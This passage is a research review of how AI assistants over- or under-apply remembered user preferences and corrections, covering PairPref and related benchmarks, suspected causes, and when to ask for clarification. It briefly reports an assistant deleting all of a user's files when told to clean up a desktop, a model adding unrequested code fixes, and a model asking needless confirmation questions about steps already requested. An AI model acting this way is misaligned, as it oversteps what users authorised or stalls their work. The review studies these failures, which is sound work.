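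Each model sees the preference in a list with 15 other memories, followed by the situation, up to five filler exchanges and the request. It handles the two situations in separate conversations. In the selection track, it chooses from the same four replies both times:

- one that follows the preference
- one that departs from the preference and acknowledges this
- one that departs from it without comment
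- one that answers some other question

The model succeeds on a pair if it follows the preference where it fits and picks either of the departures where it doesn't.

In the writing track, the model composes its own answers. The model succeeds on a pair if it uses the preference only where the preference fits and both answers suit their situations.

| Model | Chose correctly in both situations | Wrote correctly in both situations | Used the preference in both written answers |
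|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 66.4% | 9.3% | 88.7% |
| Kimi K3 | 59.5% | 10.6% | 83.6% |
| GLM-5.3 | 58.4% | 5.7% | 90.8% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 57.9% | 17.9% | 71.0% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 57.9% | 18.3% | 75.1% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 55.2% | 13.5% | 81.3% |
| Qwen 3.8 Max | 54.1% | 12.7% | 81.2% |
| Grok 4.6 | 23.6% | 3.6% | 92.0% |

All eight models did far worse at writing than at choosing, mostly because they used the preference in both situations when writing. The two tracks have different scoring rules, so their success rates aren't directly comparable, but the pattern also holds on pairs where a model chose correctly. Claude Opus 5 chose correctly in both situations on 719 of the pairs that counted in the writing track. On 641 of these (89%), it still used the preference in both of its own answers. For the other models, this share ranged from 72% to 92%.

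For example, when Claude Opus 5 chose from the list for the user who drinks only hand-poured coffee, it picked an Ethiopian pour-over if her wristband had plenty of credit and the house drip coffee if she could afford only the self-serve urn. When it wrote its own answer, it instead told her to skip the urn, buy something like a pastry and walk to another shop. The scoring model marked this answer as using her preference but not suiting the situation.

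That verdict is debatable. Someone who rules out chain coffee might well prefer a pastry and a walk to coffee from an urn. The benchmark relies on the plausible assumption that she would accept the urn, but she is fictional, so nobody can check with her. The same problem arises with real corrections whenever researchers label the scope themselves instead of asking the user.

Choosing a reply from a list is also easier than it looks. When Lu and colleagues removed the memories, five models still picked the preference-following reply 30% to 40% of the time where it fitted, but only 2% to 3% of the time where it didn't. The models could therefore work out part of the answer from the situation and the wording of the replies. Assistants don't get a list of replies in real use, so the writing track is closer to it.

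Zhou and colleagues' coding agents had the opposite problem and often failed to follow rules that applied. But following a coding rule throughout a long task is much harder than working a taste in coffee into an answer.

### What a stricter prompt changed

PairPref's standard prompt tells models to use relevant memories without forcing them into the answer. Removing this advice changed the rate of wrong choices by less than three percentage points for every model. Lu and colleagues also tried a stricter prompt explaining that a preference can be true without applying to the current situation.

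In the selection track, the stricter prompt made all eight models less likely to follow the preference where it didn't fit. For Claude Opus 5, that rate fell from 11.5% to 3.6%, but the model also followed the preference less often where it did fit, dropping from 76.4% to 67.6%. The gap between the two rates barely changed, from 64.9 points to 64.0, so the prompt mainly made the model less likely to use preferences at all. Grok 4.6 got better at distinguishing the two cases, and its gap rose from 17.7 points to 30.6.

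The stricter prompt had mixed effects on writing across the five models with results. GPT-6 Astra improved the most. Its success rate rose from 17.9% to 26.8%, and the share of pairs where it used the preference in both answers fell from 71.0% to 54.0%. GLM-5.3 and Gemini 3.5 Flash improved a little, while Kimi K3 and DeepSeek V4 Pro got slightly worse. Every model still failed on more than 70% of pairs.

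### Could the scoring explain the result?

Several of PairPref's scoring choices could make the models look worse than they are. For example, it drops a pair if either answer hedges, such as by recommending one dish if the user is alone and another if she has company. Hedged answers and invalid outputs removed between 6% and 18% of pairs, depending on the model. Hedging may be a reasonable response to an unclear situation, but even if every dropped pair counted as a success, the best success rate, for Gemini 3.5 Flash, would be only about 29%.

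Another choice is to count implicit use as use. The scoring model gives each answer 0 if it doesn't rely on the preference, 0.5 if it relies on it implicitly, and 1 if it relies on it explicitly or centrally. An answer that scores 0.5 where the preference doesn't fit makes the whole pair fail. The published averages show how much this could matter. If *m* is the average score and *e* is the share of answers that score 1, the remaining answers can score at most 0.5 each, so

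*m* ≤ *e* + ½(1 − *e*), which gives *e* ≥ 2*m* − 1

When the preference didn't fit, GLM-5.3's average score was 0.842, so at least 68% of those answers relied on the preference explicitly or centrally. Gemini 3.5 Flash averaged 0.647, so at least 29% of its answers did. Over-application is therefore common even when only explicit or central reliance counts, but the 71.0% to 92.0% in the table may include many mild cases.

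The scoring model, DeepSeek V4 Flash, is harder to check. When the researchers withheld the memories, average scores where the preference didn't fit dropped to between 0.08 and 0.16, so it doesn't detect the preference in every answer. But no person checked its verdicts on the written answers, including whether those answers suited the situation.

Two annotators judged 200 of the pairs after the researchers had revised the situations in 107 of them. Both agreed with the intended labels for 180 pairs, including all 93 unrevised ones, and both reversed the labels for 16. The models were tested on the original wording, so the check is weaker evidence about the revised pairs. Both annotators accepted the preference-following reply in only 78.5% of the situations it was meant to fit. A sensible person might therefore score well below 100% in the selection track, and the best model's 66.4% may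 be closer to human performance than it seems. The failures in writing are much too frequent for mislabelled pairs to explain.

### Other ways to overuse a preference

The preferences in PairPref are always related to the request, but assistants also bring up unrelated ones. *OP-Bench* (Hu, Long and colleagues, 2026) asked models questions on topics outside the user's known interests and scored how well they avoided unnecessary personal references. GPT-4o-mini scored 99.9 out of 100 without a memory, since it knew nothing about the user, and 48.2 with memories supplied by Mem0. With Mem0, it scored 46.2 on questions that only seemed to concern the user's interests, so these were hardly more difficult for it than unrelated questions. With a simpler system that only retrieved past text, it scored 77.6 on unrelated questions and 59.0 on seemingly related ones. GPT-4o-mini is an old model, and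 newer ones may do better on unrelated questions.

A model can also be right to consider a preference but give it too much weight. Feng, Gan and colleagues (2026), in *How Does Personalized Memory Shape LLM Behavior?*, labelled whether a preference should dominate the answer, support it alongside more general suggestions, or play no part. For example, a taste for strong rhythms should play no part when a user asks for something to help her sleep. GPT-4.1 was right 96% of the time when the preference should dominate, but 34% when it should only support the answer and 28% when it should play no part. People scored 98%, 100% and 86%. This suggests that GPT-4.1 overestimated how much preferences mattered, even though the prompt told it to judge whether they applied. A model that made the same mistake with a correction might cut a client email to two lines when the user only wanted it somewhat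 shorter.

Assistants also mistakenly let a user's preference decide questions that involve other people. In an example from *MemSyco-Bench* (Xiang, Chen and colleagues, 2026), a user who usually takes the cheapest transport is now travelling with tired parents and has to consider knee pain, so the assistant should suggest a direct or accessible route. On tasks of this kind, DeepSeek-V4-Flash followed the out-of-scope preference 17.0% of the time with the full conversation, and 15.0% to 21.7% of the time with various memory systems. The smaller Qwen3-8B did so 24.7% of the time with the full conversation and up to 57.0% with a memory system.

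Some of the memory systems had a different problem on these tasks. With Mem0, Qwen3-8B's accuracy fell from 70.0% to 13.3%, but the model followed the preference 27.0% of the time, only slightly more often than before. Most of the new errors must therefore have had another cause. The stored notes may have left out details that the answer needed.

These rates are far below PairPref's, partly because the tests count different things. Xiang and colleagues count an answer as this kind of failure if the preference leads it to the wrong recommendation. PairPref also counts answers in which the preference had a smaller influence. A developer measuring how often an assistant over-applies corrections would first have to decide how much influence counts as over-applying.

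An assistant can also apply a suitable preference so often that the user tires of it. *PersonaMem-v3* (Jiang, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) tested whether systems stopped returning to a preference after using it several times. Scores ranged from 80.5% to 98.2% in chat and from 59.8% to 84.7% when the systems ranked posts for a social media feed. Chat assistants handled repetition fairly well, though the assumption that users would find it tiresome came from psychological theory, not from users' complaints.

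Repetition is a problem even if each use would be fine on its own. A student who says "Use football examples" may enjoy the first three but be tired of them by the tenth. To represent this as scope, the situation *x* has to include the assistant's recent responses as well as the new request.

### Why models over-apply preferences

One proposed cause is that memory systems retrieve too much. Hu and colleagues found that these systems returned many entries even when a question was unrelated to earlier conversations. Excess retrieval is a well-supported explanation for personal details in unrelated answers, since a model can't repeat a detail it never receives. But it doesn't explain errors on PairPref, where the preference is relevant and the model must receive it in both situations. Xiang and colleagues found that, with three memory systems, about 61% of Qwen3-8B's errors occurred after it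 had received the relevant memory.

Models may also treat a preference as applicable just because it is on the same topic as the request. Lu and colleagues showed that topic alone can't separate the situations in PairPref where a preference fits from those where it doesn't. A classifier given only the preference and the request labelled the preference as one to use in 99.4% of pairs. When a classifier was given the situation and had to assess applicability separately from relevance, it labelled the preference as one to use in 87.9% of the situations where it fitted and 25.2% of those where it didn't. These results show why a filter based on relevance would fail, but they don't show that models rely on relevance when they write.

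Hu and colleagues suggest that models give too much attention to retrieved memories, where attention means the numerical weights a language model gives to different parts of its input. In their measurements, memories received on average more than twice as much attention as the user's question, after adjusting for length. This is suggestive, but a high weight doesn't show that the memory caused the mistake. To establish that, researchers would have to reduce the weight and see whether over-application fell while appropriate use continued. Shortening the list from 16 memories to five didn't solve the problem in PairPref, so having too many memories isn't a sufficient explanation either.

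A related idea is that models tend to reuse words already in their input. In one of Feng and colleagues' examples, a user wanted a gift for a cat, and words from an irrelevant preference, such as "reunion" and "lively", became more likely in the answer. They also report that more capable models are worse at ignoring irrelevant preferences, and suggest that these models attend more strongly to context. The evidence for that trend is thin. GPT-5 correctly ignored irrelevant preferences 12% of the time, compared with 28% for GPT-4.1 and 38% for DeepSeek-V3, but the smallest model, Qwen2.5-7B, did worst, at 6%.

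The coffee answer suggests another cause. The model may treat the preference as a goal and reason about how to satisfy it, such as by suggesting a walk to another shop. If so, more reasoning wouldn't help unless the model first considered whether the preference applied. Lu and colleagues offer this as a hypothesis. Results from Feng and colleagues fit it, though their study wasn't designed to test it. A model handled about 40% of preferences correctly with or without ordinary step-by-step reasoning, and 52% with a method called RP-Reasoner. For each way of using the preference, RP-Reasoner predicts how the user would have worded her request if she had wanted that, and compares the prediction with what she wrote. It also takes into account how plausible each use is given her preferences.

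Jiang and colleagues have experimental evidence that the form of the memory matters too. They compared models that read a user's full history with the same models reading notes they had written about the user. On three tests of restraint, the notes lowered GPT-5.5's score from about 75% to 71% but raised Gemini 3.5 Flash's from under 60% to about 70%. Adding 40 sensitive posts to the notes lowered the scores by 2.5 and 5.5 points respectively, while adding 40 ordinary posts changed them by less than a point. Because the researchers changed the input directly, this is stronger evidence of a cause than the attention measurements. However, it mostly concerns private information, so it may not apply to less private notes such as "prefers short answers."

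### What users prefer

Researchers defined the expected behaviour in all of these tests. *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026) instead asked 87 people to judge answers to their own past ChatGPT requests. They compared two answers at a time from the same model, one written with memories about them and one without, and said which they would rather receive. After quality checks, 821 judgements remained.

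| Instruction to the model | Preferred the answer with memory | Preferred the answer without | About the same |
|---|---|---|---|
| Use memory only if it would meaningfully improve the answer | 43.3% | 40.6% | 16.1% |
| Use memory where relevant and appropriate | 38.7% | 41.9% | 19.4% |
| Use memory whenever possible | 34.6% | 49.3% | 16.2% |

Users were about evenly split with the first two instructions but clearly disliked the results of the last one. Their preferences also varied greatly by model. With the second instruction, users more often preferred Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.2 with memory (48.1% to 36.5% and 44.1% to 34.9%, respectively), but strongly preferred Gemini 3.1 Pro without it (59.5% to 30.7%).

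These figures don't show how often memory helps in everyday use, because the researchers selected, for each person, the 15 pairs out of 100 in which memory had changed the answer most. Users also judged whole answers, and those written with memory were more likely to win if they were longer or had more headings, so users may have chosen them partly because they were fuller. A person who has corrected an assistant has asked for a change, so she would probably welcome more use of that correction than of a fact the assistant picked up in passing.

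People weren't entirely consistent either. Ten participants judged some of the same pairs again three days later and favoured the same answer 68% of the time. If users are equally inconsistent about when a correction should apply, even an assistant that predicted their views as well as possible would often seem to get the scope wrong.

Automatic judges chose answers with memory much more often than users did. Among pairs where users had a strong preference, users chose the answer with memory 45.0% of the time, compared with 67.2% for GPT-5.2 acting as a judge and 81.1% for Skywork, a reward model that scores answers for use in training. Developers who train assistants on such scores could teach them to over-apply what they remember. *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* didn't test this effect, but it is a plausible further cause of the failures in PairPref.

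### Do benchmarks reward leaving a preference out?

Developers also tend to improve what benchmarks measure. A June 2026 survey of 435 works by Ding and colleagues found that research on persistent agents focuses more on accumulating and retrieving information than on governing its use. But some preference benchmarks do reward a model for correctly declining to apply a preference, including OP-Bench and a benchmark by Feng and colleagues, both from January 2026. Lu and colleagues describe another, BenchPreS, also from 2026, which scores whether models apply or suppress preferences about things like tone and style in formal messages to different recipients. Such preferences are closer to "Keep client emails short" than a preference about coffee is.

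The claim fits older benchmarks better. PrefEval (2025) tests whether models follow preferences, so it has the same weakness Singh found in tests of edited facts, where using the stored information is never a mistake. Benchmarks that reward only restraint have the opposite weakness. Agents without memory got the highest overall scores on OP-Bench, and Hu and colleagues had to use a separate benchmark to check whether the memories were useful. PairPref avoids both problems because each pair tests both use and restraint.

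## What should a system do when the scope stays unclear?

Suppose a user has complained once about a long client email and now asks for an email to a colleague. If the assistant started out thinking that client emails, all emails and all requests were equally likely scopes, the probability that her correction covers this email is 0.333. Only she knows what she meant, so the assistant can't get much further by thinking harder. It can still do one of five things:

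- apply the correction narrowly and write the internal email at its usual length
- apply it broadly and keep the internal email short
- ask her what she wants
- keep the email short and tell her so
- store the correction without using it until she confirms it

### Narrow and broad defaults

If the penalty is 3 for under-application and 1 for over-application, the average penalty is 0.667 for keeping the internal email short and 1.0 for writing it at the usual length. Considering that email alone, the assistant should keep it short. But a default also affects all the emails after it, and some mistakes last much longer than others.

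She is more likely to notice a wrongly long email than a wrongly short one, and if she complains, the assistant can widen the rule. Suppose she objects to a mistake with probability *q* each time it happens. The assistant then makes the mistake 1/*q* times on average before she puts it right, so the total cost is *c*/*q*. Applying the correction is the better default when

*p* > [*c*(over)/*q*(over)] / [*c*(over)/*q*(over) + *c*(under)/*q*(under)]

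As an invented example, suppose she objects to 80% of the emails that are wrongly long and 10% of those that are wrongly short. The threshold then rises from 0.25 to 0.73, so the assistant should leave internal emails at their usual length.

| What the assistant does with internal emails | Average loss on the next email | Average loss until she corrects any mistake |
|---|---|---|
| Keeps them short without comment | 0.667 | 6.67 |
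| Keeps them short and says so | 0.667 | 1.33 |
| Writes them at the usual length | 1.0 | 1.25 |
| Asks once | Cost of the question | Cost of the question |

The second row assumes that a note raises her chance of objecting to a wrongly short email from 10% to 50%, and it doesn't count the time she spends reading notes. If the system stores the correction but doesn't apply it until she confirms it, the results before then are the same as in the third row.

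The argument for a broad default is that users shouldn't have to repeat their corrections, and that some give up, as some users of the companion agent did. In the email example, the silent broad default becomes better if the user objects to fewer than 15% of the long emails. The calculation also assumes that one more complaint fixes the problem permanently, which is optimistic for an agent that often ignores its existing rules.

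A broad default works well when the user would notice a mistake at once, as she would if she had said "Answer in Spanish" and later wanted English. It also suits corrections that ask for more care. Anthropic's *Claude's Constitution* (2026), which describes how the company wants its models to behave, says Claude should be more cautious about instructions that unlock new behaviour than about those that make it more conservative. That principle is about how far to trust an instruction, but it makes sense for scope too. If the user says "Don't send anything without showing me first" about one email, the system can safely apply that to calendar invitations. It shouldn't extend "Stop checking with me and just send it" in the same way, because a wrong guess could send something the user can't take back.

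### Applying the correction and saying so

A note like "I kept this short, as you asked me to do for the client email" shows the user that her earlier remark affected this answer. In the example, the note removes most of the extra loss from a broad default.

A note also makes her silence more informative. If she would object to half of the wrongly short emails when they carry a note, three short emails without an objection raise the probability that she wants internal emails short from 0.333 to 0.8. If she would object to only one in ten without notes, the same silence raises it only to 0.41. After a few notes, the assistant can reasonably stop adding them.

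A note on every answer would soon become tiresome, and the user might stop reading them. In a long task, the assistant can put its assumptions in the final summary instead. Anthropic's guide for developers, *Prompting Claude Fable 5.1*, includes a sample coding instruction to choose the reading that the wording and surrounding code most directly support, and to state that assumption in the summary. Anthropic reports that the full instruction substantially reduced unrequested additions, with no measurable change in task success. But the instruction also explicitly forbids such additions, so the result doesn't show what stating assumptions contributes.

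### When a question is worth asking

A question that settles the matter is worth asking if its cost to the user, *k*, is less than the loss from the assistant's best guess:

*k* < min[(1 − *p*) · *c*(over), *p* · *c*(under)]

For the internal email, asking is therefore worthwhile if the burden on her is less than 0.667. That burden includes reading the question, deciding on an answer and waiting for the email. The limit falls to 0.436 if she complains about a second client email and to 0.183 if she complains about a third, because the assistant becomes more confident that she means only client emails. A question is most valuable, at 0.75, when *p* is 0.25 and both choices have the same expected loss.

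Those limits cover only the next email. If her answer also settles later ones, the question is worth up to 1.25 after the first complaint, because that is the smallest expected loss in the table without asking. A question about a lasting rule can therefore be worth asking even when a question about one draft is not.

This assumes that she gives the right answer. If her answer is right with probability *r*, whichever scope she wants, the question is worth less. Let *A* be the loss from applying the correction and *N* the loss from not applying it. As long as the assistant should still act on the answer, the value of the question for the next email is

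min(*A*, *N*) − (1 − *r*)(*A* + *N*)

The value of asking falls from 0.667 to 0.5 if the user's answer is right only 90% of the time, to 0.167 at 70%, and to zero at 60%. People may well give unreliable answers to "Should I always keep things short?" because they are thinking about the draft they just read. "Should emails to colleagues be short too?" is easier to answer, and it concerns a case where the assistant is unsure.

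The assistant can ask right after the correction or wait until the user requests an internal email. If it asks right away, the user is already thinking about length, but the situation may never come up. If it waits, the question is about real work but may delay it. The assistant can avoid the delay by writing the email at its usual length and asking at the end whether she wants emails to colleagues shorter. If she ignores the question, she still has an email. For longer tasks, a sample prompt from Anthropic similarly tells the model to finish everything that doesn't depend on the answer before it asks.

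There is less evidence on whether models ask at the right times. Li, Yao and Zheng's test included asking the user as a possible action, but it scored models against the researchers' own labels, so the results don't show how users would react to being asked.

Anthropic says that during long tasks, Claude Fable 5.1 sometimes asks "Shall I apply this?" about a step the user has already requested. It suggests a prompt that begins by telling the model that the user isn't watching and can't answer, but warns that this can also make the model less likely to ask about ambiguous requests. PairPref's stricter prompt similarly made Claude Opus 5 less likely to follow preferences that did fit. Developers who want fewer needless questions should therefore check that the model still asks useful ones.

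### What developers tell models to do

In the January 2026 version of its constitution, Anthropic tells Claude to ask for clarification "in cases of genuine ambiguity" and warns it against assuming too much about what a user "really" wants. But Anthropic also says Claude becomes annoying and less useful when it asks more clarifying questions than necessary on simple agentic tasks. This is the company's judgement, not a finding from a user study.

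In the constitution's closest example to an unclear correction, an operator (a business that builds a product on Claude) gives the instruction "Respond only in formal English and do not use casual language", and then a user writes in French. The operator may have cared about formality and not thought of French speakers, or may have wanted English whatever language the user writes in. Anthropic wants Claude to consider which the operator most plausibly meant. If the rest of the operator's instructions don't help, Claude might answer formally in both English and French.

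Answering in both languages makes sense here because the operator usually isn't in the conversation, so Claude can't ask. The only drawback is a longer answer. When a user has just corrected an assistant, the assistant can ask her what she meant, and many corrections don't allow both readings at once. The assistant could send her a short and a long version of the internal email, but she would have to read both and choose. For coding, Anthropic's sample instruction for Fable 5.1 tells the model to implement only one reading, presumably because someone would have to maintain the extra code.

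In another of the constitution's examples, an airline instructs Claude not to discuss current weather, even if a customer asks. Anthropic compares Claude to a new employee, who would guess that the airline doesn't want to seem to give authoritative advice about delays. That guess suggests that the instruction covers a question about whether a flight will leave on time in a storm, but probably not one about the usual climate at the destination.

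Claude's constitution tends to favor narrow readings of limits on what Claude may help with. If an operator's instructions focus on customer service for one software product and a user asks a general coding question, Claude can typically help. The blogger thezvi, in *Open Problems With Claude's Constitution*, describes the default as acting broadly unless told not to. Here, acting broadly means reading the operator's instruction narrowly, since Claude doesn't treat a focus on one product as a ban on everything else.

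OpenAI's *Our approach to the Model Spec* says that when instructions conflict, a model should follow both the letter and the spirit of the instructions with higher authority. OpenAI also expects models to fill in missing details themselves during agentic work, while carefully controlling real-world effects.

The October 2025 version of OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025) gives the example of an assistant that is told to "clean up my desktop" and mistakenly deletes all the files. It advises working out which actions depend on assumptions about what the user wants, and asking questions "as appropriate". Deleting the files makes *c*(over) very large, so even a small chance of misunderstanding justifies a question. An assistant that moved the files into a folder could skip the question, because the user could easily move them back.

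OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* describe a September 2025 principle that compares the assistant to a consultant with an agreed scope of work. The assistant may take only the actions, pursue only the subgoals and incur only the costs that the user has explicitly or implicitly accepted. This principle limits what the assistant may do during a task, but it doesn't settle which later tasks a correction covers. Because acceptance can be implicit, though, the assistant faces much the same problem of working out what the user meant.

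OpenAI revised the Model Spec again on 29 October 2026. According to the company's notice, reproduced in Releasebot's *OpenAI Models Updates & Release Notes*, the revision makes faithfulness to human intent one of five core values and adds guidance on memory and personalization. The new guidance matters for corrections because a remembered remark can affect an answer long after the user made it.

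### How literally models read instructions

Anthropic describes some of its recent models as more literal than earlier ones. According to its guide *Prompting Claude Opus 4.8*, Opus 4.8 "does not silently generalize an instruction from one item to another", particularly at lower effort settings, where it thinks less. Anthropic advises developers who want an instruction to apply widely to state its scope, as in "Apply this formatting to every section, not just the first one". *Model migration anti patterns*, a checklist for developers, quotes almost the same description of Opus 4.7 from Anthropic's migration guide, which compares that model with Opus 4.6.

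Later models don't clearly continue the trend. Anthropic's *Prompting Claude Fable 5* tells developers that one short instruction can now steer most behaviours without a list of examples, and that a general request to be brief worked as well as naming each kind of wordiness. Claude Fable 5.1 can also do more than the user asked, such as fixing nearby code. These are Anthropic's own descriptions, without figures, and they concern task instructions more than corrections in later conversations.

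A model that takes corrections literally may still apply them broadly. If it reads "Keep it short" under a client email, it may shorten only that draft. But if a memory system has stored the remark as "prefers short answers", taking it literally means shortening every answer.

Giving the reason for an instruction can help. Anthropic's *Prompting best practices* contrasts "NEVER use ellipses" with a version explaining that the answer will be read aloud by a text-to-speech engine that can't pronounce ellipses. Anthropic says Claude can generalize from the explanation. A model that knows the reason could also avoid other symbols the engine can't pronounce, and use ellipses again in text that people will read. For Fable 5, Anthropic recommends recording both corrections and approaches the user has confirmed, including why each mattered. Reasons didn't help the agents that Vahdat and Vaezipoor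 tested, though, so developers should test whether they help on their own tasks.

The default is partly up to the developer. Anthropic provides two opposite sample prompts for unclear requests. One instructs Claude to infer the most useful likely action and go ahead, which suits a user who wants to hand work over. The other instructs it to offer information and recommendations until the user clearly asks for a change, which suits someone still thinking a problem through. The same person may want either on different days, so a fixed default won't always fit.

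### Waiting for confirmation

An assistant can also store a correction and leave it inactive, as TellOnce does when a rule's scope is unclear. This keeps the assistant from applying the correction too broadly, but it doesn't help the user until something prompts her to confirm the rule. If nothing does, she keeps getting the same long emails, as if the assistant had forgotten her complaint.

A repeated correction could prompt the system to save it as a lasting instruction. Anthropic advises Claude Code users to write an instruction down when they type the same correction they typed last session, or when Claude makes the same mistake a second time. *Rules*, the documentation for the coding tool Cursor, likewise recommends adding rules only after the agent has made the same mistake repeatedly.

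A second complaint is good evidence that the user wants a lasting change, but that change may still be narrow, so a system that counts complaints also needs to record what each one was about.

### Letting users state the scope

Users can avoid much of this uncertainty by stating the scope themselves, and coding tools have the most detailed controls for it. The table in Anthropic's *How Claude remembers your project* lists four levels at which people can write instructions for Claude Code:

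- a whole organization
- one user, across all her projects
- one project, shared with the team
- one user in one project

If a rule is limited to certain file paths, Claude Code loads it when Claude works with a matching file. But Anthropic points out that instructions are context for the model rather than settings the program enforces. If a user's personal rule conflicts with a project's rule, Claude may follow either one.

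Where a tool saves an instruction can also determine its scope, whatever the wording. If a user tells Claude Code "always use pnpm, not npm", it saves the instruction in its automatic memory, which normally belongs to one project on one computer. If she meant "always" to cover all her projects, she has to put the instruction in her personal file or ask Claude to do so. Claude Code shows a message such as "Saved 2 memories" when it stores something, and she can open the files to read, edit or delete them. But the message gives only a number, so she has to look further to learn that the rule covers a single project.

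Cursor lets users choose how each project rule becomes active. The last column adapts its four options to the email example.

| Rule type | When Cursor gives the rule to the model | Version for short client emails |
|---|---|---|
| Always Apply | In every chat session | Keep everything in this project short |
| Apply to Specific Files | When a matching file is in use | Keep text in the "clients" folder short |
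| Apply Intelligently | When the model finds it relevant from a description | Describe the rule as being for emails to clients |
| Apply Manually | When the user names it in chat | Mention the rule when asking for a short email |

With "Apply Intelligently", the model judges the scope, and the user can improve that judgement by writing a better description. "Apply Manually" removes the risk of the model misjudging the scope, but the user has to remember the rule each time, which is hardly easier than repeating the correction. JetBrains' *AI Assistant 2026.1 Help* describes similar choices for another coding assistant, where project rules apply to every chat by default.

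Cursor also has personal rules that apply to all of a user's projects. One of its examples, "Please reply in a concise style", is very close to "Keep it short". A user who saved her complaint about a client email as a personal rule would get concise replies in every project. Team administrators can save a rule as a draft that has no effect until they enable it, so someone can check its wording and file pattern first. If instructions conflict, team rules take precedence over project rules, and project rules over personal ones.

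A tool may not apply a rule even when its scope is clearly stated. In a post on Cursor's forum, *I am not clear on how exactly cursor rules are applied*, one user reported trying many descriptions and file patterns with several models, but the rules mostly didn't trigger. Although this is one person's experience, it shows why users need to see which rules an assistant is using. Claude Code can list the instruction files it has loaded. If the file containing a rule is missing from that list, rewording the rule won't help until the program loads the file.
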